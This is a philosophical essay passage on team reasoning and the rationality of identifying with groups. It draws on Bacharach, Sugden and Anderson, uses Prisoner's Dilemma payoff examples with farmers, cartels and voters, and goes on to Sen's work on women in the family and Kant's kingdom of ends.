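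Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma does not always require the change of agent involved in team reasoning. In an example of Schinner's, each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator 0. The average payoff is 7 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating raises the average whatever the other player does, so players who care about the average will cooperate.

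Conversation might also help the farmers cooperate. If both want the average to be as high as possible, neither gains by misleading the other, so each has some reason to believe the other's promise. In the original game, each has less reason to believe a promise, because each farmer wants the other to work whatever she plans to do herself. Gold and Colman report that Robert Aumann made this point about a similar game. The change of agent therefore matters most when people who care about the group can't talk to one another, or when there are too many of them to do so.

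Gold and Sugden think that once we accept team reasoning in Hi-Lo, we can explain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by adding only that both cooperating is best for the two players together. As a description of the reasoning, this seems right. But nobody in Hi-Lo can gain by departing from the best plan, whereas a farmer who goes back to asking "What should I do?" can gain 1. Bacharach thought that people could see the Prisoner's Dilemma as a problem for "me" or for "us", as they can see a well-known drawing as a duck or a rabbit. Although Hi-Lo shows that team reasoning can succeed where individual reasoning fails, it doesn't show that the farmer would be mistaken to see the Prisoner's Dilemma as a problem for "me".

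### A change of payoffs or a change of agent?

The game theorist Ken Binmore rejects this approach. Gold and Sugden quote his view that anyone who finds cooperation rational in a Prisoner's Dilemma has made "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". Binmore takes payoffs to represent whatever governs a person's choices. If the farmer chooses to work when she expects her neighbour to work, working must be worth more to her than staying at home, so the payoffs of 4 and 5 were wrong.

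Gold and Sugden reply that the numbers represent what each farmer wants to achieve if she thinks of herself as an individual agent. She may want something else as a member of a pair. This answers Binmore if one person can rank the same outcomes differently from these two standpoints. Binmore's definition rules that out, but it isn't evidence that people never do so.

People who accept team reasoning disagree about whether it amounts to more than a change in payoffs. In *Cooperation, Fairness and Team Reasoning*, Duijf (2021) argues, against most writers on the subject, that it can be viewed as a particular kind of payoff transformation, though many other transformations recommend acts that team reasoning rules out. *Team Reasoning Cannot Be Viewed as a Payoff Transformation* (2024) argues the opposite.

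Whether individual utility maximization can recommend cooperation depends on what may count as a payoff. Suppose a theorist gives each farmer a utility of 1 for doing her part in the group's best plan and 0 for anything else. Working is then her dominant strategy, and the theorist can describe her as maximizing her own utility. But he had to find the group's best plan before assigning these utilities, so he has already asked what the farmers should do together.

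Some current models of teamwork only change the payoffs. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) defines loyalty as how far a member identifies with her team and counts its welfare as part of her own utility. Loyal members also find effort less burdensome, and in the model enough loyalty can replace universal shirking with substantial cooperation. If loyalty made clearing a ditch pleasant, the farmer would work whatever her neighbour did. If she still found it a chore and only cared about the average payoff, there would again be two stable outcomes, and she would have no way to choose between them.

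### Anderson's route: reasons that members can share

Anderson's group also asks what "we" should do, but it looks for reasons that all its members can accept, whereas Bacharach's team looks for the plan with the highest payoff.

She starts from joint deliberation. A person who acts as a member of a group regards herself, in words that Schinner quotes, "as acting in concert with the other parties, as a single body". We can imagine this as an open meeting, an image Gold and Sugden use for team reasoning, where someone announces each premise and everybody accepts it. The farmer can hold the meeting in her head by considering what she could say to her neighbour about Saturday that would count as a reason for both of them.

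Anderson takes her idea of a collective agent from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who calls it a *plural subject*. In Gilbert's account, people form one when each openly expresses readiness to commit with the others to doing something as a body. Her standard example is two people walking together. They have an obligation to each other, so if one strides ahead without a word, the other can fairly complain. Strangers who happen to be walking side by side have no such obligation. Gold and Sugden stress that Gilbert means this obligation to follow from what a commitment is, not from morality. Two burglars who have agreed to rob a house would therefore have the same kind of obligation to each other.

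The farmers have exchanged promises, so on Gilbert's account they are already a plural subject with regard to the ditch. This is harder to say of millions of voters who have never met. Gold and Sugden also note that Gilbert offers no explicit model of collective choice, so her account leaves open what a plural subject should do. Kurata (倉田, 2025), in *チーム推論の理論* ("The Theory of Team Reasoning"), observes that theorists of team reasoning and philosophers such as Gilbert share the basic idea of adding a "we" to the "I" of individual action. Team reasoning and Anderson offer different accounts of how that "we" decides.

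She proposes the universalizability test. She holds that members of a collective agent, simply by being members, commit themselves to acting only on reasons that every member could accept. Schinner works through her voting example. The members of a party want their candidate to win, but on election day one of them finds it slightly inconvenient to go to the polls. As an individual, she may think this a good enough reason to stay at home, because her vote will almost certainly make no difference. As a party member, she has to ask whether *we* could treat a small inconvenience as a reason not to vote. Nearly every member will face some small inconvenience that day, so if they all accepted it as a reason, hardly any would vote and their candidate would lose. The inconvenience therefore fails the test as a reason, and she should vote.

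Other reasons for staying at home can pass the test, and Schinner suggests that severe illness is one. A party can easily do without the few members who are severely ill. The farmer's wish for a free Saturday fails for the same reason as the voter's inconvenience. Her neighbour has the same wish, and if both acted on it, the ditch would stay blocked.

The test also supports voting in a safe seat, even though concern for good results could not justify it. The seat would not be safe if every supporter stayed at home because her own vote was unlikely to matter.

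Members of a group don't always have to do the same thing. Anderson allows that a group may adopt conditional policies, which all members share but which have them act differently according to their circumstances. Suppose a party has 1,000 members and needs 600 votes. Its members could all accept a policy of staying at home with a probability of 0.3, perhaps by each drawing a card, but they couldn't all accept a policy of staying at home whenever it suits them. Under the first policy, about 700 would vote, the number would almost never fall below 600, and about 300 people would each save an hour.

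### When the highest total and a shared rule differ

In the farmers' game, both working gives the highest total and also treats both farmers alike, so Bacharach's method and Anderson's agree. Schinner regards them as compatible, because the joint action that passes Anderson's test may well be the one that maximizes the team's utility. But it need not be. Suppose the farmer who stays at home while the other works gets much more than before:

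| | Neighbour works | Neighbour stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| **First farmer works** | 4, 4 | 0, 10 |
| **First farmer stays at home** | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

Staying at home is still the dominant strategy, and both farmers still do better if both work than if neither does. (Gold and Sugden's definition would exclude this game because it requires each player to prefer mutual cooperation, worth 4 here, to an even chance of being the exploiter or the victim, worth 5.) The total is 8 if both work, 2 if neither does, and 10 if exactly one does. A group that wants the highest total should therefore have one farmer do all the work for nothing.

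Unequal roles are not objectionable in themselves. A good sports team needs most of its members to forgo the starring role (New Statesman, 2020), and they can all accept this if one of them is the best striker. But the two farmers are in identical positions. Both might accept that the total is higher when only one works, but neither can give the other a reason for being the one who stays at home. Each can truthfully say "I would get 10", and if both acted on that, they would get 1 each.

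Suppose both farmers must follow the same rule and cannot communicate. The rule can still be to work with some probability *p*. Each farmer's expected utility is then 4*p*² + 10*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)², which simplifies to 1 + 8*p* − 5*p*². This is highest when *p* is 0.8. Both farmers then work 64% of the time, exactly one works 32% of the time, and neither works 4% of the time. Each has an expected utility of 4.2, slightly more than the 4 she would get if both were certain to work.

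Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, derive the general formula. When a lone cooperator gets 0, both players should always cooperate unless a lone defector gets more than twice the payoff for mutual cooperation. Here a lone defector gets 10 and mutual cooperation gives each player 4, so a mixed rule is better. Sasidevan and Sinha think that even selfish players should follow it, because two equally rational people in the same position will expect to reach the same strategy. This is hard to accept for separate individuals, because if the farmer is sure that her neighbour will work with a probability of 0.8, she can expect 3.2 by working and 8.2 by staying at home. She has a reason to follow the rule only if she already regards it as one that she and her neighbour share.

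A conditional policy can do better still if the farmers can meet beforehand. They can agree to toss a coin and have the loser work. The total is then always 10, each farmer expects 5 before the toss, and both can accept the policy because it favours neither. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) makes a similar point about another game. For any Pareto-efficient outcome, someone can invent a team utility function that makes it the best plan, so team reasoning can support either of two lopsided outcomes. A Kantian approach, in which each player asks what rule everyone should follow, is more restrictive and should support giving the two outcomes an even chance.

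Bacharach could respond by giving the group a different objective. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, explains that team reasoning doesn't require the group to maximize a total or an average, and that Bacharach expected people's group objectives to include principles of fairness. If the group cares enough about equality, it will rank 4 for each farmer above 10 for one and nothing for the other. But the fairness would come from the objective the group happens to have, whereas in Anderson's account it comes from what the members can say to one another.

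In *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, Sugden (2014) also objects to sacrificing one member for the sake of the total. He distinguishes the *collective* interest of a team, as a single entity, from the *common* interests of its members. He wants team reasoners to aim at common interests by taking part in practices that benefit every member. Each member must get more than she could have guaranteed herself whatever the others did. In the game above, the farmer can guarantee herself 1 by staying at home, so a plan that leaves her with 0 is not a mutually beneficial practice.

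Sugden adds a second condition, that every part of the group must benefit from what the rest contribute. He imagines three drivers stuck in a snowdrift. Digging a way out costs 6 in all, shared equally among those who dig, and brings each driver a benefit of 4. If all three dig, each gains 2. If two dig while the third sits in her car, the diggers gain 1 each and the third gains 4. Everyone is better off than if nobody had dug, but Sugden denies that the benefit is mutual, because the third driver has done nothing for the others. The total gain can't be used to tell these cases apart, because it is 6 whether one, two or three of them dig.

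### What the farmer must expect of her neighbour

The argument that Gold and Sugden set out assumes it is common knowledge that every member identifies with the group. Real farmers and voters seldom know this much about each other. Bacharach, Sugden and Anderson disagree about how much assurance a member needs before it is rational for her to do her part.

Bacharach asks for none. He thinks that people think as "we" only with some probability, and that anyone who doesn't will reason as an individual and stay at home. A team reasoner should take that risk into account when choosing the best plan for the group. Suppose that each farmer thinks as "we" with probability *g*, and that those who do plan to work. The group's expected average is then 4*g*² + 5*g*(1 − *g*) + 3(1 − *g*)², or 3 + 2*g*² − *g*. If everyone plans to stay at home, the average is 3, so the plan to work is better when *g*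 is above 1/2. It gives an average of 3.48 if *g* is 0.8, but only 2.92 if *g* is 0.4.

The altruist, by comparison, needed only a 1 in 4 chance that her neighbour would work. She treated her neighbour's choice as given and asked what she should add to it. Bacharach's team reasoner compares plans for both farmers before anyone knows who will follow them. A plan to stay at home guarantees 3, while a plan to work may leave either farmer working alone.

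If *g* is 0.8, a farmer who thinks as "we" should work, despite a 1 in 5 chance that her neighbour will take advantage of her. Bacharach accepts this, since he wanted to explain experiments in which some people cooperate and find that their partners have defected. With other payoffs, she should work even if her neighbour is certain to stay at home. Gold and Colman give an example in which two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. The total is 5 if one player cooperates and 2 if neither does, so a team reasoner who cares about the total should cooperate with a known defector, even though she will get nothing. In the game with a payoff of 10, the farmer would give up 1 to add 9 to her neighbour's payoff.

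Sugden thinks this leaves out reciprocity. On his view, a person who is willing to cooperate need not do so unless she has adequate assurance that the others will too. Gold and Sugden compare her willingness to ratifying a treaty that takes effect only when enough countries have signed. She has bound herself, but her commitment has no effect until the others have bound themselves too. She might get the assurance from a public promise or from experience. In a town where strangers usually give each other directions, for example, someone who stops to help can reasonably expect others would help her.

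Assurance means only that the farmer won't be exploited if her belief is true. She would still do better by staying at home, so assurance does not make cooperation a matter of self-interest.

Because Sugden relies on existing practices, he doesn't require them to be the best possible. Drivers benefit from conventions about who gives way to whom, even though nobody could work out those conventions by reasoning about the ideal flow of traffic. This is sensible, but it means that in Hi-Lo, both players clicking on B also counts as a mutually beneficial practice, since each gets £1 and the most she could have guaranteed herself was £0. Gold and Colman point out that Sugden's later theory therefore no longer selects A as the only solution.

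Roth (2014), in *Team Reasoning and Shared Intention*, argues that if team reasoning is distinct from individual reasoning, a team reasoner's expectation that the others are team reasoners too must be rational without resting on evidence in the usual way. Sugden's examples of what gives this assurance, such as promises and past behaviour, look like ordinary evidence. If Roth is right, a person who waits for such evidence before thinking as "we" is still partly an individual predicting what other individuals will do.

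Anderson's position is closer to what Roth describes. According to Schinner, Anderson holds that identifying with others is rational when everyone knows that everyone is willing to join in if the rest do. But she regards this knowledge as sufficient, not necessary. Without it, a person may still trust the others and see herself as part of an "imagined common agency". A voter can do this with millions of people she will never meet and who could never give her the assurance that Sugden asks for.

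Schinner finds it unclear how far this trust may go, and suggests that a person needs reasons for trusting. The farmer has a reason because her neighbour made a promise, but if he had broken every earlier promise, it would be hard to call her trust rational. Anderson's conditional policies offer a way to deal with this. Both farmers could accept the policy "work, unless you have good reason to think that the other won't". A farmer who follows it doesn't need proof that her neighbour will turn up, and she needn't work if he is a known cheat. She may still end up clearing her end of the ditch while a neighbour she had no reason to doubt doesn't turn up.

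## What makes it rational to identify with one group and not another?

A farmer should work if she asks "What should we do?" but stay at home if she asks "What should I do?", so she still needs to know which question to ask. Anderson's answer starts from what she calls the Priority of Identity to Rational Principle. She writes, as quoted by Schinner, that the principle on which it is rational to act depends on "a prior determination of personal identity, of who one is".

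"Prior" refers to the order of justification. Any defence of maximizing one's own expected utility already assumes that one is acting as a separate individual. Anderson does not reject the standard theory, but she thinks it binds only people who act from that standpoint.

A critic assumes what he is trying to prove if he tells the farmer that it is irrational to think of herself and her neighbour as "we" because she will get 4 when she could have had 5. That loss counts against her choice only if she is acting as a separate individual, which is the standpoint he is defending. A team reasoner would make the same mistake if she called the individual standpoint irrational because it leaves the pair with 3 each when they could have had 4. Anderson therefore claims only that her principle establishes "a rational permission to identify with others", not a duty to do so.

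Schinner finds this a convincing reply to the critic, but points out that it gives the farmer no positive reason to identify with her neighbour. It may not even show that she is permitted to, because there could be other objections to joining a group. For example, the group's aims might be vile, or its other members might not want her.

Sugden, explaining the thought behind Bacharach's theory, makes the stronger claim that the question "Who am I?" is logically prior to rational choice. He reasons that an action is rational for an agent if it can be expected to achieve that agent's objectives, so it makes no sense to ask whether an action is rational until we have said who the agent is. Anderson needs only a weaker claim. She can allow that people have reasons for their identities, as long as those reasons don't come from a principle that already depends on one of those identities.

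### Prisoners and cartels

If people may identify with others, they may do so for bad purposes. Suppose that both suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma are guilty of robbing a shop and injuring its owner. If they think as "we", they should both stay silent, thereby cooperating perfectly against the shopkeeper and anyone they may rob next. Schinner, citing Anderson, notes that it might be rational for a prisoner to stay silent if she identifies with the other prisoner, but to confess if she identifies as a citizen or a human being.

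Firms in a cartel cooperate in the same way. Suppose two firms have secretly agreed to keep their prices high. The first two numbers in each cell below are the firms' profits in millions, and the third is what their customers lose compared with full competition. The customers lose nothing if either firm cuts its price, because they can all buy from the cheaper one.

| | Second firm keeps its price high | Second firm cuts its price |
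|---|---|---|
| **First firm keeps its price high** | 4, 4, −6 | 0, 5, 0 |
| **First firm cuts its price** | 5, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0 |

The firms' profits match the farmers' payoffs. Keeping prices high is worth 8 to the two firms together, and competing is worth 6. Including the customers lowers the value of keeping prices high to 2 but leaves the value of competing at 6.

The universalizability test depends on the group in the same way. Suppose a manager wants to cut her price because her firm would earn more. If both firms acted on that reason, the cartel would end, so among the firms her reason fails, as the farmer's wish for a free Saturday did. But if the group includes the customers, the managers would have to find a reason for high prices that the customers could also accept, and higher profits are not such a reason.

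Acting as "we" is not always morally better than acting as "I". A manager who cared only about her own firm would cut the price, as the public needs her to. Competition authorities use this self-interest by offering leniency to the first firm that confesses, much as the prosecutor does in the story.

Anderson rejects two simple rules for deciding whom to identify with. The first is to identify with everyone who shares your dilemma. This would unite the farmers, but it would also require each prisoner to identify with the other, and each firm with its rival. The second is to identify only with people who have already shown that they are willing to cooperate. This would keep many good groups from forming, because someone has to act before the others have evidence of that willingness. It would also permit a cartel whose members have been loyal for years. Both rules leave out how the group affects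 people outside it.

### Three levels of justification

Schinner calls the missing argument the *justification problem*: why is it rational to act as a member of a group and not as a separate individual? She divides the question of identification into three levels:

1. Why is it rational to identify with any group at all?
2. If it can be, which groups is it rational to identify with? It may be rational to identify with the local wind band but not with a cult that demands that its members abandon the people they love.
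3. When these groups conflict with one another, or with what a person wants for herself, which should win? A footballer who belongs to a political party may have a match at exactly the time when the polls are open.

Schinner observes that the more identification commits a person to, the harder it may be to justify. Anderson's version may therefore need a stronger defence than Sugden's, because it binds the farmer at once to reasons she and her neighbour can share, whereas Sugden's lets her wait for assurance.

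Anderson's answer at the first level is that people already belong to groups by the time they can ask this question. She thinks that people come to see themselves as individuals only by being committed members of several groups, whereas economists treat an individual's interests as complete before she joins any group. For example, a girl may find that her family, her school and her team want different things from her on the same afternoon. In deciding between them, she begins to think of herself as someone who sets her own priorities. If this is right, no one can choose whether to join a group without already belonging to others.

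Schinner finds this plausible at first sight, but notes that strictly speaking it sets the first question aside without answering it. It undermines the idea that group membership is foreign to a rational individual, but it explains how people become able to choose, not how they should use that ability. The farmer may owe her independence of mind to her family and village, and still ask why she should act as anything but a separate individual this Saturday.

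The person who sets these priorities, whom Anderson calls the "individual self", cannot be the separate individual who maximizes her own utility. In the farmers' game, the utility maximizer is one party to the conflict, so she cannot also be its judge. Schinner complains that Anderson does not explain what the judge would use to decide. If she sets aside everything she values as a friend, a musician or a voter, and her personal preferences too, very little seems to be left. Schinner suggests that the judge might still have her personal values, if we don't count those among her preferences.

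It is just as unclear what the utility maximizer wants. Schinner imagines someone whose band is giving a concert that many of her friends will attend. As a friend and band member, she should go, but leaving those ties aside, she would prefer to stay at home. If the "separate individual" has only preferences like this, they cover a small part of what most people care about. If she also has the person's deeper values, she will often go to the concert for reasons of her own, and the conflict will be less common.

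### Can instrumental reasoning choose the agent?

Gold and Colman think that no argument from *instrumental* rationality, which concerns the best means to a given goal, can solve the justification problem. If they are right, this rules out the simplest solution, which would be to show that thinking as "we" gets people more of what they want. An instrumental argument has to start from a goal, and every goal belongs to some agent. So someone who asks which agent she should be must first adopt some agent's goals, which already assumes an answer.

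In the farmers' example, judging the payoffs from either standpoint gives the farmer a reason to adopt that same standpoint. If she judges by her own payoff, the best arrangement is for her to think as "I" while her neighbour thinks as "we", which gives her 5. If she judges by the pair's average payoff, it is best for both of them to think as "we", which gives an average of 4.

The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that a theory of rational choice should nevertheless say what the unit of agency ought to be. She wrote that individuals can recognize that a group they belong to could bring about outcomes they prefer to any they could bring about alone. Gold and Colman consider two ways of reading this.

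On the more natural reading, the individual's goals take priority. But if groups can be agents too, we need a reason to rank the individual's goals above the group's. One possible reason is that individuals make the choices. Gold and Colman reply that, strictly speaking, a choice is made by a person at a moment. Someone who stays up until three and is exhausted at work the next day can be modelled as a series of "timeslices" with conflicting preferences, which can face a Prisoner's Dilemma with one another. Most people think the whole person's interests should prevail over those of the timeslice making the choice. If so, the fact that individuals make the choices doesn't show that their goals come before the group's.

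Team reasoning leaves everyone better off, but that also doesn't settle which group it is rational to identify with. The New Statesman essay accepts that each of us gains from certain kinds of team thinking, but denies that this makes individual rationality fundamental. Likewise, the two farmers do better as a pair when both work, but that doesn't show that the pair is fundamental.

Gold and Colman cite Nicholas Bardsley, who says that asking "what am I to do?" or "what are we to do?" already "presupposes a first person singular point of view". The person asking is an individual, but that need not decide whose goals count. Gold and Colman's own example of the timeslices suggests this, because a person thinks at a single moment and can still think on behalf of her whole life. Similarly, the farmer can think alone and still think on behalf of the pair.

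On the other reading of Hurley, we should compare possible groups using a goal that belongs to no particular agent. Donald Regan's *cooperative utilitarianism*, which Gold and Sugden describe, uses such a goal. Each person should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best consequences for everyone, given how the rest behave. This does distinguish good groups from bad ones. A manager who followed Regan's theory would cut her price whatever the other firm did, because cutting raises the total from 2 to 5 if the other firm's price is high, and from 5 to 6 if it is low.

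The drawback is that Regan's manager already aims at the good of everyone. Gold and Colman note that philosophers have looked for a reason for a rational agent to adopt moral ends since at least Plato's *Republic*, without finding a satisfactory one. If an argument assumes such an end in order to select the group, its agreement with morality could hardly count as a discovery about rationality.

Gauthier has run into the same difficulty. Gold and Colman report that in a 2013 reworking of his theory he contrasts maximizing, where each person makes the best reply to what others do, with "Pareto-optimization", which they consider equivalent to team reasoning. He holds that rational people will Pareto-optimize when they interact, since they could agree to it. But he recognizes that he has no argument showing that this is part of instrumental rationality.

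Gold and Colman conclude that an argument for identifying with a group has to draw on something other than instrumental reasoning, such as morality or a richer, Kantian idea of reason on which goals themselves can be rational or irrational. Their argument also counts against the egoist. If instrumental reasoning cannot require the farmer to think as "we", it cannot require her to think as "I" either. This supports Anderson's permission but does not help the farmer decide how to use it.

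### Is identifying with a group something people choose?

Bacharach thinks identification depends on how a person *frames* a situation, meaning the concepts she uses to think about it. If she thinks about it in terms of "we", she reasons as a member of the group, but he does not claim that she ought to identify with it.

He did expect "we" to come to mind more readily in games where separate reasoning may leave everyone worse off than they need be. He thought Hi-Lo would prompt it reliably, and the Prisoner's Dilemma less so. A farmer who compares both farmers working with both staying at home will notice what they have in common, but one who notices that her neighbour could stay at home while she works will see an opponent.

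The prisoners and the cartel members are in a game with the same structure as the farmers' game, so they should think of themselves as "we" just as easily. The shopkeeper and the customers are not players, and nothing in the game's payoffs would lead the players to think of them. Bacharach may well be right about when people identify with one another, but the conditions that lead them to do so are also present in the harmful cases, so we can't use them to determine when people should.

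Another objection, from Sugden, is that Bacharach's hypothesis brings in team reasoning only where individual reasoning might fail. He imagines a baker who hands over a loaf and a customer who then pays. Each gets 2 from the exchange and 0 if there is no sale. If the customer runs off without paying, each gets −1, in her case because she risks being caught and the baker won't serve her again. Self-interest is enough to make both of them behave well, so nothing in the game would prompt them to think as "we". Yet Sugden holds that people may think this way even when no problem requires it, so the baker and customer could still see the sale as something they do together for their mutual benefit.

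Sugden, unlike Bacharach, treats identification as something people can choose. He sets out a pattern of cooperative reasoning that he says "any player might endorse", but he doesn't claim that it is valid for players who don't endorse it. Schinner takes "might" to mean that endorsing it is rationally permissible, and complains that Sugden gives no argument even for this.

Sugden's requirement of mutual benefit narrows the choice of groups, but it compares what people get with what they could secure without cooperating, rather than with what they could fairly expect. So it doesn't rule out the cartel, where each firm gets 4 and could have guaranteed itself only 3. Counting the customers as players might not help either. If the firms could refuse to sell to them, customers could guarantee themselves nothing better than going without, and they may be better off buying at the high price.

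Some philosophers doubt that people can choose rationally between "I" and "we". Raimo Tuomela assumes that they can, and the philosopher Petersson discusses this assumption in an article on team reasoning. Schinner reads Petersson as very sceptical about it. If the sceptics are right, the farmer cannot decide to identify with her neighbour as she might decide to buy a spade. But the justification problem would remain. People cannot simply decide to believe that it is raining, but we can still ask whether their belief is justified, and they may lose it when they look out of the window. Likewise, a loyalty that someone never chose may weaken when she thinks about what her group is doing.

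### Sen on choosing within constraints

This kind of reflection is central to Sen's account. In *Identity and Violence* (2006), he argues that people belong to many groups at once and have to decide how much each one matters. As Schinner reads him, a person can reason about which identities to accept and how much weight to give each of them, which varies with the situation. When a passenger collapses on a train, it matters more that the woman in the next seat is a doctor than that she supports a particular football club.

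People make these choices within constraints, and Sen stresses that one of them is how other people see us. Someone may think of herself simply as a citizen, but that cannot by itself stop officials and neighbours from treating her as a foreigner.

The economist Mozaffar Qizilbash examines these constraints in "Identity, Reason and Choice" (2014). He distinguishes three meanings of "identity": how a person sees herself, how others see her, and which groups she belongs to. He argues that once we separate these, Sen's arguments imply only minimal constraints on choice. For example, a man born into a low caste did not choose his birth and cannot easily change how others treat him. But neither fact forces him to think of himself mainly as a member of that caste, or to take its traditional rules as his reasons.

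Anderson's argument concerns how a person sees herself when she deliberates, which is where Qizilbash finds the most freedom. But how others see her limits what she can achieve as a member of a group. If the woman's neighbours will not accept her as one of them, she can still ask what "we" should do about the village school, but she may find nobody to act with her.

When the constraints on identity are weak, people also have more to decide by reasoning. Nothing about being a manager forces someone to identify with the cartel, so she cannot excuse herself by saying that this is who she is. But to know that she *should* identify more widely, she needs a standard for comparing her identities, and Sen's insistence that she think about it does not supply one.

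### May the cost of an identity count against it?

One obvious consideration is the disadvantages of adopting an identity. Schinner shows that this creates a difficulty for Anderson. If a party member may stop thinking as a party member because she finds voting slightly inconvenient, she will go back to acting as a separate individual whenever voting has any disadvantage for her, and she will decide every case by expected utility after all. The priority principle seems to rule this out, because the inconvenience should not determine the standpoint from which she judges it.

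But if the burden on a member can never count, a party member who is abroad on election day may have to fly home to vote, which hardly seems rational. Anderson could answer that all the members could accept an exception for people who are far away, since there are few of them. Schinner replies that this misses her question, which is whether a heavy burden can be a reason to give the identity less weight even when the group could not accept it as an exception. She imagines a green party member for whom one holiday that requires flying is extremely important. The members could not all accept this as a reason to fly, but it might be a good reason for her not to act as a party member on this occasion.

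One way out is to compare the burden of voting with what the whole group can achieve. Suppose a candidate's victory would be worth 100 to each supporter, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the election. As a separate individual, a supporter should vote only if the burden on her is less than 0.01. But she could instead compare everyone voting with nobody voting. The joint effort is then worth 100 to her, minus the burden of voting. An hour in a queue, with a burden of 1, gives her no reason to leave the group, but a flight home, with a burden of 150, does.

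The same comparison works for the farmers. The farmer gets 4 if both work and 3 if neither does, so she has no reason to stop thinking as "we". If she hurts her back and working together becomes worth only 2 to her, she does have a reason to stop. The comparison excludes the 5 she could get by leaving the work to her neighbour. Costs can therefore count without bringing back expected utility, as long as the gain from free riding doesn't count.

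Under this rule, whether a person should remain in a group still depends on her own interests, so the rule resembles Sugden's mutual benefit and has similar limits. It gives the managers no reason to leave their cartel, since they get 4 from it and 3 without it. It would also let a man leave any group that asked him only to help other people's lost children, if he gained nothing from belonging. At most, then, people can use it to decide when they may leave a group that exists for its members' benefit.

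People could also abuse it by changing their minds whenever they faced a particular sacrifice. Schinner thinks that someone may reasonably give her green identity little weight because she likes to fly. It is more troubling if she gives it great weight except when she is about to go on holiday. If people drop an identity whenever it would require them to give something up, it is hard to distinguish from the preferences it was supposed to govern.

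The comparison also doesn't help the footballer whose match clashes with the election. She gains from belonging to both the club and the party, and neither asks too much of her, but she can't be in two places at once. Anderson thinks she should settle such conflicts from the standpoint of a wider group that includes both.

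## Why should the group grow to include all of humanity?

Anderson develops the idea of a wider group through Sen's work on the position of women in the family. A wife who bargains for herself may do badly, and a wife who thinks only of what is good for "us" may do worse. Anderson thinks the wife needs to belong to other groups besides the family, and then to find a standpoint from which she can judge between them.

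### Women and the family

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, points out that the members of a household cooperate to increase what they have, but their interests conflict when they divide it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a couple have 12 between them if they live together. If they separated, the husband would have 5 and the wife only 1, because she has no land or wages. Living together therefore gains them 6. If they bargain as separate individuals and split this gain equally, he gets 8 and she gets only 4, because she would fare so much worse alone.

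Identifying with the family can leave her with even less. Suppose if she gave her husband 2 units' worth of her food and medical care, he could earn 1 more unit. The family would then have 13 units, 11 for him and 2 for her. If she wants only what is best for the family as a whole, she will agree to this.

Anderson's universalizability test ought to protect her, because it requires a reason that every member of the family could accept, and she could object to getting 2. But to object, she has to think of herself as having her own claims. Sen reports a common observation that a typical woman in rural India would find a question about her personal welfare unintelligible, or would answer it by describing her family's welfare. Some authors concluded that the idea of personal welfare may not apply in such societies.

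Sen disagrees, because an undernourished woman is badly off whether or not she says so. He adds that inequalities often survive by "making allies out of the deprived". When he wrote, poorer countries had about 97 women for every 100 men, compared with 106 in Europe and North America. He calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched the African average.

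As Pauer-Studer reads Anderson, egoism could free a woman in this position from oppressive commitments. But many women already count their husbands' and children's well-being among their own preferences, so they don't approach the family as bargainers. Anderson concludes that neither egoism nor identification with the family should govern how women live.

Outside work can improve the wife's position. If she takes a job and could now have 3 on her own, living together gains the couple only 4, and splitting that gain equally gives her 5 and her husband 7. Sen thinks outside work can also sharply change how women see their own interests, which is the effect that matters most to Anderson. For example, the wife might work in a garment workshop and belong to a union there. One evening her supervisor wants her to stay late, her mother-in-law expects her to cook, and the union is meeting. None of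 these groups can tell her how to divide her time among all of them, so she has to decide for herself.

Anderson uses the term *individuality* for setting one's own priorities in this way. It differs from egoism because the woman is still a wife, a worker and a union member when she decides, and she may well give up her evening for one of the others. But she no longer assumes that the family's claim comes first.

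It is less clear that she needs several groups to reach this point. *Cooperative conflicts and gender relations* analyses games designed to show how husbands and wives in Uganda managed household money, and questions Sen's emphasis on women's low sense of their own welfare. Anderson could reply that wives who know their own interests have relatives, friends and neighbours outside the household who also make claims on them. But a hungry woman can surely object to her share of the food without belonging to another group, such as a union.

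A job may also just give her a second set of people to obey. Conflicting demands give her a chance to set her own priorities, but they don't ensure that she will or determine what those priorities should be.

### From the workshop to the kingdom of ends

Anderson thinks the woman can settle her priorities only from a standpoint that covers the family, the workshop and the union together. If she decides as a member of just one of these groups, she has already favoured it. She might instead ask, as a member of the town that contains all three, what working hours and division of housework everyone there could accept. But the town has conflicts with other towns, and the country with other countries. Anderson says that harmonizing the demands of different groups requires us to "transcend our various parochial identities".

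Anderson describes her method in a footnote. She calls her reasoning dialectical and takes Hegel as her model. She starts from the narrow identities people already have, and shows that these create problems people cannot solve, or experiences they cannot understand, without taking a wider view. People can come to the wider view without first accepting a moral principle, as long as they find their present standpoint too narrow for the problems it creates.

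Anderson gives two examples of a community wide enough to include all the others. One is Rawls's "social union of social unions", from *A Theory of Justice* (1971). For Rawls, a social union is a group whose members share an aim and value what they do together for its own sake, as the players in an orchestra do. A just society contains many such groups, and its citizens also share the aim of maintaining the just institutions that leave room for all these groups. But Rawls was thinking of a single society, so his idea extends Anderson's community only to the nation.

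Her other example is Kant's kingdom of ends, an imagined community of all rational beings in which everyone helps to make the laws they obey and no one treats anyone else merely as a tool. Anderson's test is "universalizability among those with whom one rationally identifies", so as the group grows, more people have to be able to accept a member's reasons. The cartel's reason for high prices fails once the group includes the customers, and the guilty prisoner's reason for silence fails once it includes the shopkeeper. When the group includes everyone, its members have no outsiders to exploit, and Anderson holds that the principles of rational choice are then the principles of morality.

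This is the most ambitious of the three claims about how rationality and morality coincide, but it holds only for people who identify with all of humanity. Anderson admits that she has "no argument that would show" that reason requires anyone to do so. She holds that people are rationally permitted to identify with others, so a person who identifies with humanity and does her duty is not being irrational. But Anderson has not shown that someone who identifies only with her country, or only with herself, is being irrational either.

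As Pauer-Studer points out, Anderson instead offers a practical case. Some problems, such as global environmental ones, can be solved only by worldwide cooperation. She also thinks history gives the wider view some support, because people who adopted it noticed ways of solving shared problems that they would otherwise have missed.

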